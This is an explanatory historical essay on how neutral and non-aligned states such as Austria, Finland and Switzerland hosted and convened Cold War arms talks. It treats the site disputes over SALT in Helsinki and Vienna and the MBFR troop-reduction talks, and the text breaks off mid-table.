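# Neutral and non-aligned states as hosts and conveners of Cold War arms diplomacy

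## Neutral and non-aligned states in a divided Europe

During the Cold War, a few European states belonged to neither of the military alliances that divided the continent. Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland were neutral, and Yugoslavia, Cyprus and Malta were non-aligned. Between 1955 and 1989, the United States, the Soviet Union and their allies conducted much of their arms diplomacy in these states, chiefly in Geneva, Vienna and Helsinki. Diplomats from these countries also called some of the meetings and drafted parts of the agreements.

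The United States, Canada and ten European countries founded NATO in April 1949, and under Article 5 of its treaty each member treats an armed attack on one as an attack on all. West Germany joined in May 1955, and within days the Soviet Union and seven East European states formed their own alliance, the Warsaw Pact. By the end of that year both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs, and even governments that agreed on little else had reason to discuss limits on weapons.

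Arms negotiations could last for years, and delegations needed offices, housing and secure lines to their own capitals. In the rival's capital they worked under the watch of the rival's police, and going there could look like a concession. Even the United Nations had its headquarters on American soil, in New York. The superpowers could manage without neutral ground for a few days, as when Richard Nixon went to Moscow in 1972 to sign the first agreements on strategic arms, but long negotiations were easier in a third country.

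In 1953, while four foreign armies still occupied Austria, its foreign minister, Karl Gruber, asked Winston Churchill to propose Vienna for a conference of the great powers. According to *From Non-alignment to Neutrality* (Gehler, 2005), Churchill did not object but expected the Russians to prefer Berlin; Stockholm also came up but drew little enthusiasm. The great powers' foreign ministers met in Berlin early the next year.

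### Neutrality in law and in peacetime policy

A neutral state stays out of military alliances so that it can stay out of other states' wars. The *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907, ICRC text) makes a neutral power's territory inviolable and bars states at war from moving troops or munitions across it. The neutral power must prevent such acts on its territory, and using force to do so is not a hostile act. It need not stop private firms from selling arms to either side, but any restriction it imposes on that trade must apply equally to both.

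These rules govern wars between states, and the two blocs never went to war with each other in Europe. For four decades the neutrals therefore practised neutrality policy, which is what a government does in peacetime to convince others that it would stay out of a future war. The Swiss Federal Council's *Clarity and guidance on neutrality policy* (2022) likens the law of neutrality to the nucleus of an atom and the policy to the electrons that move around it with some freedom. Staying out of alliances is the least negotiable part of the policy, since a state that owes its allies help in war cannot also promise to stay out.

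Neutral governments differed in how strictly they interpreted neutrality. In 1954 Swiss officials under the jurist Rudolf Bindschedler set out a strict reading of a neutral's obligations in an internal paper. The paper had no official authority, but according to Legal Anthology's *Bindschedler Doktrin* it may help to explain why Switzerland felt unable to join the European Economic Community. Switzerland also stayed out of the United Nations until 2002, whereas Sweden joined in 1946 and Austria and Finland in 1955, all while still calling themselves neutral. Governments can still change their policy, as Finland and Sweden did by joining NATO in 2023 and 2024. The Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) reports in *Neutrality* (2026) that Swiss voters rejected a stricter definition of neutrality by 70 per cent to 30 in September 2026.

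A neutral state need not be neutral in its opinions. By the Swiss Federal Council's own account, Switzerland was firmly aligned with the West ideologically and economically after 1945. Two rivals can therefore agree to meet in a neutral country even if they think its government leans toward one side. The country only has to be acceptable to both, meaning that both are willing to meet there.

A non-aligned state makes a political choice not to join either bloc and usually belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, which held its first summit in Belgrade in September 1961 with 25 countries. Non-aligned states do not promise to stay out of future wars, so many of them are not neutral, although every neutral state is militarily non-aligned. Non-aligned leaders insisted on the difference. In December 1954, Josip Broz Tito of Yugoslavia and Jawaharlal Nehru of India declared that their policy was an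 active attempt to bring about collective peace, not neutrality, which they associated with passivity.

### How five states came to their positions

Switzerland first declared itself neutral in 1674, when France invaded the neighbouring Franche-Comté, and the great powers recognised its permanent neutrality in 1815. Swiss governments have treated neutrality as a means to security and prosperity and have kept it out of the constitution's list of national aims, as the foreign ministry explains in *Neutrality as an instrument* (FDFA, 2026). Neutrality protects a country only if other governments respect it. Swiss governments therefore have a motive to host conferences and carry messages, since these services give other governments a reason to respect it. Geneva, once the seat of the League of Nations, already had the buildings and staff for conferences.

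**Sweden** adopted its policy of neutrality in the nineteenth century after bad experiences in great-power politics, and no treaty obliged it to continue. In 1948 it proposed a defence union with Denmark and Norway outside both blocs. Washington wanted those two countries in NATO, as Johanna Rainio-Niemi recounts in Crump and Erlandsson's *Margins for Manoeuvre in Cold War Europe* (2020), and they joined in 1949. Sweden now lay between NATO's northern members and a Finland under Soviet pressure, so it had good reason to want low tension around the Baltic. Swedish diplomats specialised in disarmament from the early 1960s, which served that interest and gave a country of fewer than eight million people a hearing.

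Austria became neutral as part of the bargain that ended its occupation. According to Austria-Forum's *Neutralität*, an Austrian delegation promised in the Moscow Memorandum of 15 April 1955 to practise neutrality on the Swiss model. On 15 May, Austria and the four occupying powers signed the State Treaty, which restored Austrian independence but did not mention neutrality. Parliament adopted neutrality in a separate law on 26 October. The *Constitutional Law on the Neutrality of Austria* (1955), as published by International Constitutional Law, declares the country's permanent neutrality "of her own free will" and rules out alliances and foreign bases.

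How freely Austria chose neutrality is debatable. The Soviet Union made it a condition of withdrawal, but Austrian ministers had already suggested an alliance-free status in 1953, as Gehler shows, and asked Nehru to sound out Moscow. They wanted Austria's own institutions to uphold its neutrality, without binding agreements with other powers, and Gruber publicly criticised the Finnish example.

The new Austrian state then had to find a use for its position between the blocs. Bruno Kreisky, foreign minister from 1959 to 1966, tried to mediate between Nikita Khrushchev and Willy Brandt, the mayor of West Berlin, over the city, according to Austria in USA's *Austrians as Cold War Mediators*. The attempt failed, and the Berlin Wall went up in August 1961, two months after Khrushchev and John F. Kennedy had met in Vienna.

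Finland lost two wars to the Soviet Union between 1939 and 1944, and it claimed neutrality while bound by a security treaty it had signed with Moscow in 1948. In 1955 the Soviet government agreed to give up its naval base at Porkkala, near Helsinki, and dropped its objection to Finland joining the Nordic Council. Finland's neutrality had no standing in international law, so it depended more than Austria's on what other governments said and did. Rainio-Niemi, in Crump and Erlandsson, sees neutrality as a way for Finnish leaders to gain room beyond the relationship with Moscow. A conference in Helsinki attended by Western delegations would be a public sign that others took Finland's neutrality seriously.

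Yugoslavia's communist government had won power with little help from the Red Army and would not take orders from Stalin, who broke with it in 1948. It accepted Western aid, and in 1953 and 1954 it signed defence agreements with Greece and Turkey, both NATO members, which no neutral state could have done. As relations with Moscow improved after Stalin's death, Tito looked for partners among the former colonies and helped to found the Non-Aligned Movement. Conferences and multilateral diplomacy protected Yugoslavia from isolation and gave it more influence than most countries its size. Cyprus and Malta, which became independent from Britain in 1960 and 1964, also joined the movement, and in the 1970s the three non-aligned states began to work with the four neutrals as the N+N group.

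### Why the superpowers accepted them

A state that declares itself neutral can host rivals only if both agree to come. At first neither superpower placed much value on neutrality. In 1950 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, called the neutralisation of countries such as Austria illusory, arguing that an agreement would restrain only the states that respected international law. American officials softened around 1952, when they began to praise Switzerland for its citizen army and anti-communist public. At the 1954 Berlin conference, Acheson's successor, John Foster Dulles, called neutrality an honourable status for a nation that chose it voluntarily.

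Soviet leaders first used talk of neutrality to weaken support for Western alliances. From 1955, according to Rainio-Niemi, in Crump and Erlandsson, they also promoted neutrality across Asia and Africa and presented the chance to mediate in conflicts as one of its benefits.

The United States welcomed neutrality selectively. In Manila in 1956, Vice President Nixon contrasted neutrals who shared American principles and would defend them with "neutralists" who drew no moral distinction between the communist and the free world. The European neutrals belonged to the first group, in which some American observers included even Finland, but many newly independent states did not.

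The political scientist George Liska argued more generally that the more evenly two contenders are matched, the more a third party counts, however weak it is. This helps explain why small states had any influence in a contest between two superpowers, but not why the rivals went to Vienna and Helsinki and seldom to the capitals of Asia or Africa. Western writers of the time thought that a mediator needed a stable society, trained diplomats and a good deal of self-restraint, and they doubted that new states had these. Some of this was condescension, but experienced foreign ministries were a real advantage.

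### Good offices, convener, host and mediator

The basic rules for third parties also date from 1907. Under the *Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes* (1907), in the Centre for International Law's text, any state outside a dispute may offer good offices or mediation, even during a war, and the parties may never regard the offer as an unfriendly act. The third state's proposals are only advisory. Mediation ends as soon as one party or the mediator declares the proposals unacceptable. While it lasts, both sides may keep mobilising unless they have agreed otherwise.

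The convention pairs good offices with mediation without distinguishing between them. American governments did distinguish them in the 1948 Pact of Bogotá. The Organization of American States' text of the pact defines good offices as bringing the parties together so that they can reach a solution between themselves. Swiss usage is much broader and also covers hosting and mediation. The narrow meaning is more useful for identifying what a third state does.

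In an invented case, Arland and Borland have each put missiles on islands in the strait between them, and neither government will approach the other first. Cavia, a small nearby state, belongs to neither side's alliance.

Cavia's foreign minister telephones both governments, learns that each would send an ambassador if the other did, and tells them so. Cavia has lent its good offices by bringing the parties together without proposing terms.

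Suppose that Cavia goes further and proposes a conference on the strait. It invites Arland, Borland and four other coastal states, suggests an agenda, and settles with them who gets a vote and whether the islanders may send a delegation. Cavia is then the convener, the state that proposes a meeting, invites the parties and settles the terms of attendance. Those terms can shape the result before the parties begin to discuss weapons.

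Cavia is the host because the delegations meet in its capital and its government provides a hall, visas, police and secure telephone lines. A host may take part in the talks, or it may have no seat and learn about them from the newspapers.

After three months the talks stall because Arland wants to count launchers and Borland wants to count warheads. Cavian diplomats carry proposals between the two delegations, then write a draft that would limit launchers now and start talks on warheads within two years. This makes Cavia a mediator, meaning a third party that works on the substance of the negotiations.

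A third state takes on more risk as it becomes more involved. If the talks collapse, a host loses some money and a little prestige, while both sides may blame a mediator's draft. A mediator also faces greater demands. According to guidance on UN Peacemaker, a United Nations website for mediators, it should treat all sides fairly and have no material interest in the outcome. Taken literally, that would have barred every European state from mediating on European security, since each stood to gain or lose by the result. The neutrals, including Switzerland, for example, secured a sentence in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 that recognises a state's right to neutrality.

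### Meetings and bodies, 1955–1989

Four names recur in the diplomacy of these years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) were American-Soviet negotiations on long-range nuclear weapons. In the Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions talks (MBFR), NATO and Warsaw Pact states discussed troops in central Europe. The Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE) brought together 35 states from inside and outside the two blocs, and later reviewed its results at follow-up meetings. The host cities were in neutral or non-aligned countries, except for Madrid and Reykjavik.

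| Date | Meeting or body | Place | Position of the host state |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1955 | Summit of American, Soviet, British and French leaders | Geneva | Neutral |
| 1957 | IAEA begins work | Vienna | Neutral |
| June 1961 | Kennedy–Khrushchev summit | Vienna | Neutral |
| November 1969 – May 1972 | SALT I talks (signing in Moscow) | Helsinki and Vienna | Neutral |
| November 1972 – August 1975 | CSCE, from preparatory talks to Final Act | Helsinki and Geneva | Neutral |
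| November 1972 – June 1979 | SALT II talks (signing at the Carter–Brezhnev summit in Vienna) | Mainly Geneva | Neutral |
| October 1973 – February 1989 | MBFR talks | Vienna | Neutral |
| October 1977 – March 1978 | First CSCE follow-up meeting | Belgrade | Non-aligned |
| November 1980 – September 1983 | Second CSCE follow-up meeting | Madrid | NATO member from May 1982 |
| November 1985 | Reagan–Gorbachev summit | Geneva | Neutral |
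| October 1986 | Reagan–Gorbachev summit | Reykjavik | NATO member |
| November 1986 – January 1989 | Third CSCE follow-up meeting | Vienna | Neutral |
| December 1989 | Bush–Gorbachev summit | Malta | Non-aligned |

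## A site for two rivals: the SALT talks in Helsinki and Vienna

The United States and the Soviet Union were the only participants in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, and neither wanted help with the substance, but they needed a place to meet. They announced the talks on 1 July 1968, the day the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, as the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs noted in *Bilateral Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT)* (1975). Seven weeks later Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and President Lyndon Johnson postponed the talks. Richard Nixon's administration revived them in 1969, and American and Soviet officials argued about the site from June to December.

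### Vienna or Helsinki

On 11 June 1969 the American secretary of state, William Rogers, told the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the talks could begin at the end of July. They had discussed Geneva before, but Rogers now thought it less desirable because of the other activities there, and he mentioned Vienna and Helsinki as alternatives. He also suggested that one side's team might spend a couple of weeks in the other's capital before the governments fixed a permanent site. His report to Nixon appears in an *Editorial Note* by the Office of the Historian, the State Department office that publishes American diplomatic records.

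Gerard Smith, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and would lead the American delegation, sent Rogers his own ranking of sites nine days later. By then, Rogers had already named Helsinki to Dobrynin. Smith wanted a site that would reduce what he called the "circus" aspects of SALT. He ranked Washington and Moscow first, followed by Vienna and Geneva, with Helsinki last. In his memoirs he objected that Helsinki lay almost at Leningrad's "back door" and was unfit for negotiating in winter, and that many Soviet agents were known to operate in Finland.

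On 12 September Rogers again named Helsinki, telling the Finnish foreign minister, Ahti Karjalainen, that Washington was thinking of proposing it as one possible site. Karjalainen replied that Finland would be pleased, provided both powers wanted it. Rogers also called Finland a neutral "in the best sense" and said that he found Swedish neutrality harder to understand, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Finland* (1969). So Rogers had no complaint about the Finnish government, and the American objections to Helsinki concerned its location, its weather and the Soviet agents there.

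Austria had reason to expect American support. In March Nixon had told Chancellor Josef Klaus that Austria was important as a mediator between the communist bloc and the free countries, according to *Memorandum of Conversation* by the interpreter Harry Obst (1969). On 22 September Rogers promised Foreign Minister Kurt Waldheim that he would push for Vienna if the Soviets responded favourably on SALT. Waldheim replied that Soviet agreement mattered too, because of what the choice would mean for Vienna as an international meeting place. His government had already raised the idea with Moscow but received no reply.

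Waldheim suggested several reasons for the silence, which Rogers passed on in his telegram to Washington. Sudeten Germans, whom Czechoslovakia had expelled after the Second World War, had recently held a meeting in Vienna. The Austrian press had attacked the Soviet Union on the anniversary of the invasion of Czechoslovakia. The Soviets might also feel they owed the Finns something for offering Helsinki as the site of a European security conference. Janos Gereben, an American reporter who covered the opening of the talks, thought Austria was the main cause, and wrote in *Salt and Pepper* (1969) that Moscow wanted Helsinki in order to avoid Vienna.

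Soviet officials gave a simpler explanation. On 20 October Dobrynin handed Nixon a draft announcement that proposed Helsinki and 17 November. Nixon, who preferred Vienna, asked why. Dobrynin replied that the site made little difference to the Soviet Union, but Rogers had proposed Helsinki in June and Moscow had agreed. Nixon objected that Rogers had been under instructions to point out Helsinki's difficulties. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Dobrynin joked that all Rogers had told the Soviet foreign minister was "to hell with 'Sinki". He then suggested that the talks might begin in Helsinki and move on to Vienna, and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, saw no insuperable difficulty.

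Smith wanted to keep opposing Helsinki, but Rogers felt that the Soviets had accepted one of the options the Americans had offered, and that this amounted to a contract. Smith disliked "losing this first trick in the SALT game" and feared that the talks, once settled in Helsinki, would be hard to move. He obtained White House guidance that the United States would not accept Helsinki for later phases. On 25 October the two governments announced the opening of the talks.

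The choice of site came up again before the first round ended. In December Smith reported from Helsinki that his Soviet counterpart, Deputy Foreign Minister Vladimir Semenov, seemed to insist on staying there. Nixon told Kissinger to remind Dobrynin that "we gave in on Helsinki and why not Vienna", though he would also have accepted Geneva. Kissinger telephoned the ambassador that evening, 19 December, and recalled their October conversation. In the Office of the Historian's *Transcript of Telephone Conversation*, he acknowledges that the Soviets had problems with Vienna and asks for a compromise. Dobrynin agreed to consult Moscow. The delegations adjourned on 22 December and met again in Vienna on 16 April 1970, a date Moscow had chosen.

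### Why alternation settled the matter

From then on the delegations changed cities with every round. Smith had to give up his condition that they not return to Helsinki, and the Soviets had to work in a city whose government and newspapers had annoyed them.

| Round | City | Dates | Main business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helsinki | November – December 1969 | Each side's general views; a working programme |
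| 2 | Vienna | April – August 1970 | First specific proposals |
| 3 | Helsinki | November – December 1970 | Dispute over American aircraft based near the Soviet Union |
| 4 | Vienna | March – May 1971 | Deadlock over the scope of an agreement, until the announcement of 20 May |
| 5 | Helsinki | July – September 1971 | Draft agreements |
| 6 | Vienna | November 1971 – February 1972 | Joint draft of a treaty on missile defences |
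| 7 | Helsinki | March – May 1972 | Final texts |

Rogers and Waldheim had discussed a similar arrangement a month before Dobrynin proposed his. If the Soviets pressed for Helsinki, the Americans would suggest six months in each city, "for climatic reasons". This reason was convenient because it implied no criticism of either host. The actual schedule did not follow the climate, since the first two Helsinki rounds took place in November and December, and the delegations spent the spring and summer of 1970 in Vienna.

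Alternation worked because it made each choice temporary. Smith feared that a first meeting in Helsinki would commit the Americans to Helsinki for years. Once both sides expected to move after a few months, they had little reason to object to a round in the city they liked less, since it set no precedent. The negotiators already went home between rounds to consult and collect new instructions, so changing cities didn't interrupt their work. They had to run secure offices in two cities, but both governments already had embassies there.

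The arrangement also spared the two powers from ranking the neutrals. A Soviet veto of Vienna would have been a public judgment on Austria, which Waldheim wanted to avoid. The Soviet delegation's arrival in April 1970 showed that Moscow still found the city acceptable, despite the quarrels over the Austrian press.

Austria and Finland had little say in where the talks were held. Finland got the opening round even though Austria had lobbied Moscow and Finland had not. Nixon, Kissinger and Dobrynin settled the choice in Washington. When Dobrynin asked for the October meeting with Nixon, Kissinger checked that Dobrynin had not gone through the State Department and said he would keep it that way.

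### What the hosts supplied

The Finns opened the talks with a ceremony and then withdrew. The two delegations began in the state banquet hall, the historian David Tal writes in *SALT Begins*. According to Gereben, the hosts told the diplomats there that they would now leave them to their work.

The working sessions alternated between the two embassies, so Finland did not supply the negotiating rooms. The embassies suited both sides better than a Finnish conference hall would have, since each side controlled its own premises and could search them for microphones. The negotiators tossed an American quarter to decide who would speak first. The Soviets called tails and won, and the Americans hosted the first session. TIME's *Smiles and Suspicion at SALT* (1969) reports that workmen had removed a glass partition between two offices in the American embassy to fit a conference table, and that there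 was barely space for the negotiators and translators.

The Finns' largest effort went into looking after the journalists covering the talks. TIME counted 220 foreign correspondents at the opening, and Gereben put the number of journalists at 300. The government gave them a press centre in a hotel banquet hall, staffed by multilingual students, with 40 new teletype machines, 40 telephones and a team of operators two floors below. Finnair offered half-price domestic flights, and there were two receptions a day.

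Several hundred reporters came to Helsinki, but they had almost nothing to report. Smith and Semenov had agreed to keep the meetings secret and to give no press briefings. One day's official news, which Gereben quotes in full, was that the negotiators had met for one hour and 35 minutes. The Soviets proposed the ban and the Americans accepted it. It helped the talks, because a delegation that cannot publicise its offers has less reason to design them for an audience. It also kept the reporters from affecting the talks, so the risk of the circus Smith feared depended less on the city than he supposed.

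Gereben also disputed the State Department's argument that Helsinki was too small and lacked Vienna's facilities. He thought Finland's communications were better than Austria's and considered the shortage of entertainment an advantage for negotiators.

Smith's warning about spies proved better founded. American security officers suspected that the KGB had bugged three apartment buildings within a hundred yards of the delegation's offices. On 19 November, two days after the opening, the director of the CIA told Kissinger about an incident involving Soviet intelligence, the details of which are redacted. Smith gathered his whole delegation, repeated the security warnings and required everyone to report contacts with Soviet citizens. Kissinger (1969), in *CIA Report on Soviet Intelligence Activities at Talks in Helsinki*, told Nixon that such activity was not surprising and that Smith's precautions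 were enough. The CIA had considered whether the Soviets wanted to provoke an official protest that they could present as American sabotage of the talks. Helmut Sonnenfeldt of Kissinger's staff found the agency's interpretation a bit far-fetched.

Both sides could thus tolerate espionage as a nuisance. The Finnish police could guard the delegations against demonstrators or an attack, but nobody expected them to stop the KGB from eavesdropping on the Americans.

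In Vienna the government took similar care and added more ceremony. Plainclothes policemen stood guard across the city, and a special team searched the sewers for bombs, TIME reported in April 1970. Waldheim met Smith and Semenov at the main door of the Belvedere, the palace where Austria had signed its State Treaty fifteen years earlier. Klaus Lanzinger's diary entry *SALT Negotiations in Vienna* (1970) records that both heads of delegation recalled the treaty in the opening session. Nixon also mentioned it in his *Message to Ambassador Gerard C. Smith*, in which he thanked Austria for its arrangements and called the choice of building appropriate. For Austria, the ceremony was a good part of the reward, because the two superpowers were publicly connecting their negotiations with Austria's treaty.

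The Austrians learned little about the talks. In July 1971, after two rounds and months of negotiation in Vienna, the foreign minister, Rudolf Kirchschläger, discussed Nixon's opening to China with the American ambassador. He said he assumed that the Americans had used SALT to prepare the Soviets for the news, and he feared for the talks if they had not. The ambassador's report records no reply.

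### The channel in Washington

Smith and Semenov did not control the talks either. Tal notes that Smith had to clear his statements with Washington during the first round. Before the second round began, Kissinger and Dobrynin had agreed to discuss the main questions without Smith.

Dobrynin and Kissinger made the arrangement over two meetings. At dinner on 22 December 1969, Dobrynin proposed that they meet regularly and take one topic at a time. A week later he told Kissinger that Moscow wanted him to bring matters of high policy to Kissinger and leave routine business to the State Department. Kissinger suggested that they discuss SALT to see what sort of agreement was conceivable, for example whether it should be limited or comprehensive. Dobrynin wanted SALT very high on the list because his government would probably decide its approach in February and March. The negotiators could then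 work out the details, according to Kissinger's record in *Memorandum of Conversation*.

The back channel, a confidential line between the White House and the Soviet leadership that bypassed both delegations, ran alongside the Vienna round from April to August 1970. The Office of the Historian's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970* includes several conversations between Kissinger and Dobrynin in Washington, one of them on the presidential yacht. In July, Kissinger's staff prepared a secret message to Smith, his chief negotiator. An aide wrote in a covering note, also in the collection, that the message gave Smith "very few details" because Kissinger had not felt that more was necessary.

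Kissinger had several reasons to work this way. Raymond Garthoff, a member of the American delegation, recalled in an interview published by the National Security Archive that a comprehensive agreement on offensive weapons had come to look unattainable. The White House wanted to explore something more limited, and it preferred to do so through Dobrynin because the delegation represented all the interested agencies. *Nixon and Arms Control*, published by the University of Virginia Press, adds that Nixon was under political pressure to produce a settlement, as opposition to the Vietnam War was growing and Congress was doubtful about paying for missile defences. Kissinger was avoiding other parts of the American government, and he would have had the same motive wherever the delegations met.

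By the end of 1970 the delegations were stuck on what an agreement should cover. The Soviets wanted to count any weapon that could reach the other side's territory. This would have included American aircraft in Europe and on carriers, but not the Soviet missiles that could reach only Western Europe. Semenov pressed for this definition in Helsinki. The CIA's *Verification Panel Meeting* (1970) records that Kissinger's interagency committee on SALT discussed the Soviet demands at the White House on 8 December. The Soviets also wanted to begin with anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming missiles, and leave offensive weapons for later. The Americans refused to limit defences while the Soviet Union went on adding missiles.

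Kissinger and Dobrynin resolved the deadlock, and on 20 May 1971 the two governments announced that they would concentrate on an ABM treaty and, together with it, agree on certain measures to limit offensive weapons. Smith learned of the understanding only when it was ready to be announced. In his *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger lists it first among the results of his channel with Dobrynin, ahead of the Berlin agreement and the Moscow summit. He had an interest in crediting the channel, but Garthoff, who worked for the delegation that Kissinger bypassed, also describes it as the place where the White House explored a limited agreement.

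### What the delegations settled

The May understanding determined which weapons the two sides would discuss and in what order. It contained no treaty text, and it left open whether the limits would apply to missiles on submarines. The delegations had to turn its few sentences into obligations for both armed forces. In July 1971 the White House sent the American delegation further instructions on the draft agreements for the fifth round in Helsinki, in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 120* (1971).

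The first Helsinki round produced a working programme for the later ones and gave each government an early idea of what the other would accept. Smith described American forces in detail, including 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles and 656 on submarines. The Soviet delegates rejected inspections on their territory and argued that satellites could verify compliance instead. In a memorandum to Nixon of 23 December 1969, Kissinger reported the conclusion that this insistence on national means of verification sharply narrowed the range of realistic proposals. He also noted Soviet hints of interest in a fairly simple agreement. The 1972 agreements were limited in scope, and each side verified them with its own satellites and other technical means.

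Much of the later work was slower and more technical. The ABM Treaty forbids mobile missile defences on land, for example, and the negotiators had to establish what counted as mobile. On 5 May 1971, in Vienna, the American delegation said it understood the ban to cover any launcher or radar that was not of a permanent fixed type. It asked for the Soviet view, and asked again in Vienna the following January. On 13 April 1972, in Helsinki, the Soviet delegation replied that there was a general common understanding on the matter. The two governments published the exchange with the treaty. Without it, they could have interpreted the ban differently and built different systems. Settling the point took eleven months and three rounds of talks, and Kissinger and Dobrynin would probably not have spent their own meetings on it.

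The delegations also supervised working groups on the danger of accidental war. These groups prepared two smaller agreements, which the governments signed in Washington in September 1971. One required each side to notify the other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The other added satellite links to the hotline between Washington and Moscow.

The leaders again handled the hardest remaining question, submarines. Kissinger flew secretly to Moscow in April 1972 to discuss it, and Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev took up the unresolved issues at their summit in May. The delegations finished the texts in Helsinki and flew to Moscow for the signing on 26 May.

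Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements. The ABM Treaty allowed each side 200 defensive interceptors. The Interim Agreement froze the number of offensive missile launchers for five years. According to the Arms Control Association's *Fifty Years Ago, the First Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Began*, the Soviet Union kept 1,607 silos for intercontinental missiles and 740 launch tubes on submarines, while the United States kept 1,054 silos and 656 tubes. The agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile, and both sides later added warheads.

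### How much the neutral sites mattered

The United States and the Soviet Union struck the decisive bargains of SALT I in Washington and Moscow, where no neutral state had any role. Their delegations did the long work between those bargains in Helsinki and Vienna. Kissinger and Dobrynin had counted on having these venues when they left the details to the negotiators.

The talks may not have required neutral ground. Smith, who wanted them to succeed, would have preferred to alternate between Washington and Moscow. Police surveillance in those capitals would have been a drawback, but an equal one for both sides. Neutral cities may have helped most when relations were bad. American troops entered Cambodia two weeks after the talks opened in Vienna, and Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours in May 1972, while the delegations were finishing their texts in Helsinki. Neither delegation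 had to decide whether to walk out of its rival's capital. But Soviet leaders received Nixon in Moscow two weeks after the mining, so they could evidently separate arms control from Vietnam when they wanted an agreement.

Helsinki or Vienna could have hosted all seven rounds alone, and so could Geneva. Geneva hosted most of SALT II, even though the other activities there had put Rogers off in 1969, as well as the commission that the ABM Treaty set up to deal with complaints about compliance. With two or three suitable cities to choose from, the superpowers did not need to offer a host more than prestige, and Finland and Austria did not ask for a voice in the talks.

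## A host with no seat at the table: the troop-reduction talks in Vienna

Nobody expected Finland or Austria to join SALT, which concerned only American and Soviet weapons. Austria had a better claim to join the Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions talks (MBFR), held in Vienna from 1973 to 1989, because it bordered two of the countries whose territory they covered, West Germany and Czechoslovakia. Nineteen states negotiated, including Norway and Turkey, but Austria only provided the site.

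### Who negotiated

Twelve NATO members and all seven Warsaw Pact members discussed forces in West Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. Brady (1981), in *Negotiating European Security*, lists eleven "direct" participants, which had troops in this area: those seven countries, the United States, Canada, Britain and the Soviet Union. The other eight (Denmark, Norway, Italy, Greece, Turkey, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria) had no troops there and would not have signed an agreement, but took part because they belonged to an alliance. France, a NATO member with troops in West Germany, did not take part.

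NATO had proposed such talks in 1968, and by 1973 the Nixon administration also had a domestic reason to want them. Senator Mike Mansfield was leading calls to bring American soldiers home from West Germany, and the administration could argue against withdrawing them unilaterally when it might get Soviet withdrawals in return. Soviet leaders were less interested but, in Brady's account, went along with the talks so that the West would attend the CSCE, the wider security conference.

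### How Vienna replaced Geneva

In November 1972 the NATO governments invited the Soviet Union and four of its allies to exploratory talks in Geneva. On 18 January 1973 the Soviet government accepted the proposed opening date of 31 January but asked to meet in Vienna and to let any interested European state take part on an equal basis.

Dobrynin had given Kissinger an advance copy of the reply, and Sonnenfeldt analysed it for him. Sonnenfeldt thought Moscow had proposed Vienna for two reasons. It wanted to rule the city out as a site for the CSCE, and it wanted Austria to issue the invitations, which could then go to "all Europeans". Austria would then have been the convener of the talks as well as their host. Sonnenfeldt expected a wrangle within NATO over Vienna but saw no particular problem with the city himself. He opposed a blanket invitation.

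Kissinger gave way on the choice of city. On 19 January he told Dobrynin that he was quite favourable to Vienna but did not want to press his allies hard to accept it, and that the British had been especially difficult. On 24 January NATO publicly pointed to the preparations already under way in Geneva but did not rule out Vienna. The next day Kissinger advised Dobrynin to insist on Vienna "in a nice way", against the preference of Kissinger's own alliance, and promised American support.

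Kissinger would not yield on whom to invite, telling Dobrynin in the same conversation, "But we don't want to invite the neutrals," according to the transcript published by the Office of the Historian. Dobrynin called this a problem and complained that the Americans were proposing bloc-to-bloc talks, and Kissinger asked whether that was bad.

The Soviet Union defended the neutrals' right to attend but offered them little. Dobrynin's talking points recommended inviting other European states "for tactical reasons", to express their views, but only the states reducing their forces would take decisions. Sonnenfeldt presumed that the offer was meant to placate countries such as Romania and Yugoslavia. On 26 January Dobrynin agreed that delegations from the two alliances should simply arrive in Vienna, which left Austria with no invitations to send. He reserved the right to bring up the neutrals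 later, but when the Soviets asked to leave the talks open to other countries, NATO refused.

The preparatory meetings took five months. Some were held in the Vienna building of the International Atomic Energy Agency, where Reuters' *Austria* (1973) shows the delegates arriving. The delegates argued over whether the reduction area should include Hungary, which had some 40,000 Soviet troops. The Soviets said that if it did, it should include Italy too. They also objected to the word "balanced", which implied that the larger side should cut more. The West conceded both points but reserved the right to raise Hungary again. The Heritage Foundation's *Mutual Balanced Force Reduction in Europe* (1977), a critical paper from a conservative American think tank, counts these as two significant NATO concessions before the bargaining began. Kissinger had privately offered to leave Hungary out before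 the delegates met, on 25 January.

From October the delegations met in the Hofburg, the former imperial palace. John Thomson, who led the British delegation, suspected that the Viennese were disappointed by such unglamorous visitors.

### The ceiling and the count

In November 1973 both sides presented plans. NATO proposed a "common ceiling" of about 700,000 ground troops in the area for each alliance. In the first phase, the Americans would withdraw 29,000 soldiers and the Soviets a tank army of 68,000 men with 1,700 tanks. The other direct participants would make their cuts in a second phase.

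The Warsaw Pact proposed equal cuts. Each side would first remove 20,000 men, then every state would reduce its forces by 5 per cent and later by another 10 per cent, for a total of about 17 per cent. The cuts would include aircraft and nuclear weapons, and each country would then have a national ceiling.

West Germany supplied nearly half of NATO's troops in the area, so a national ceiling would have affected it most. If Belgium or Britain later reduced its army, the West Germans could not have made up the difference. Christoph Bluth, who studied newly available archives on the talks, concludes that the Eastern side sought to limit West German military capabilities while preserving its own advantages.

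The two sides disputed the size of those advantages. In June 1976 the Warsaw Pact gave its first figures, reporting 805,000 ground troops in the area. Western governments counted over 150,000 more. The cuts needed to reach 700,000 therefore depended on whose count the negotiators used, as these rounded figures from Brady show.

| Forces in the reduction area, 1976 | Ground troops | Cut needed to reach 700,000 |
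|---|---|---|
| NATO | 791,000 | 91,000 |
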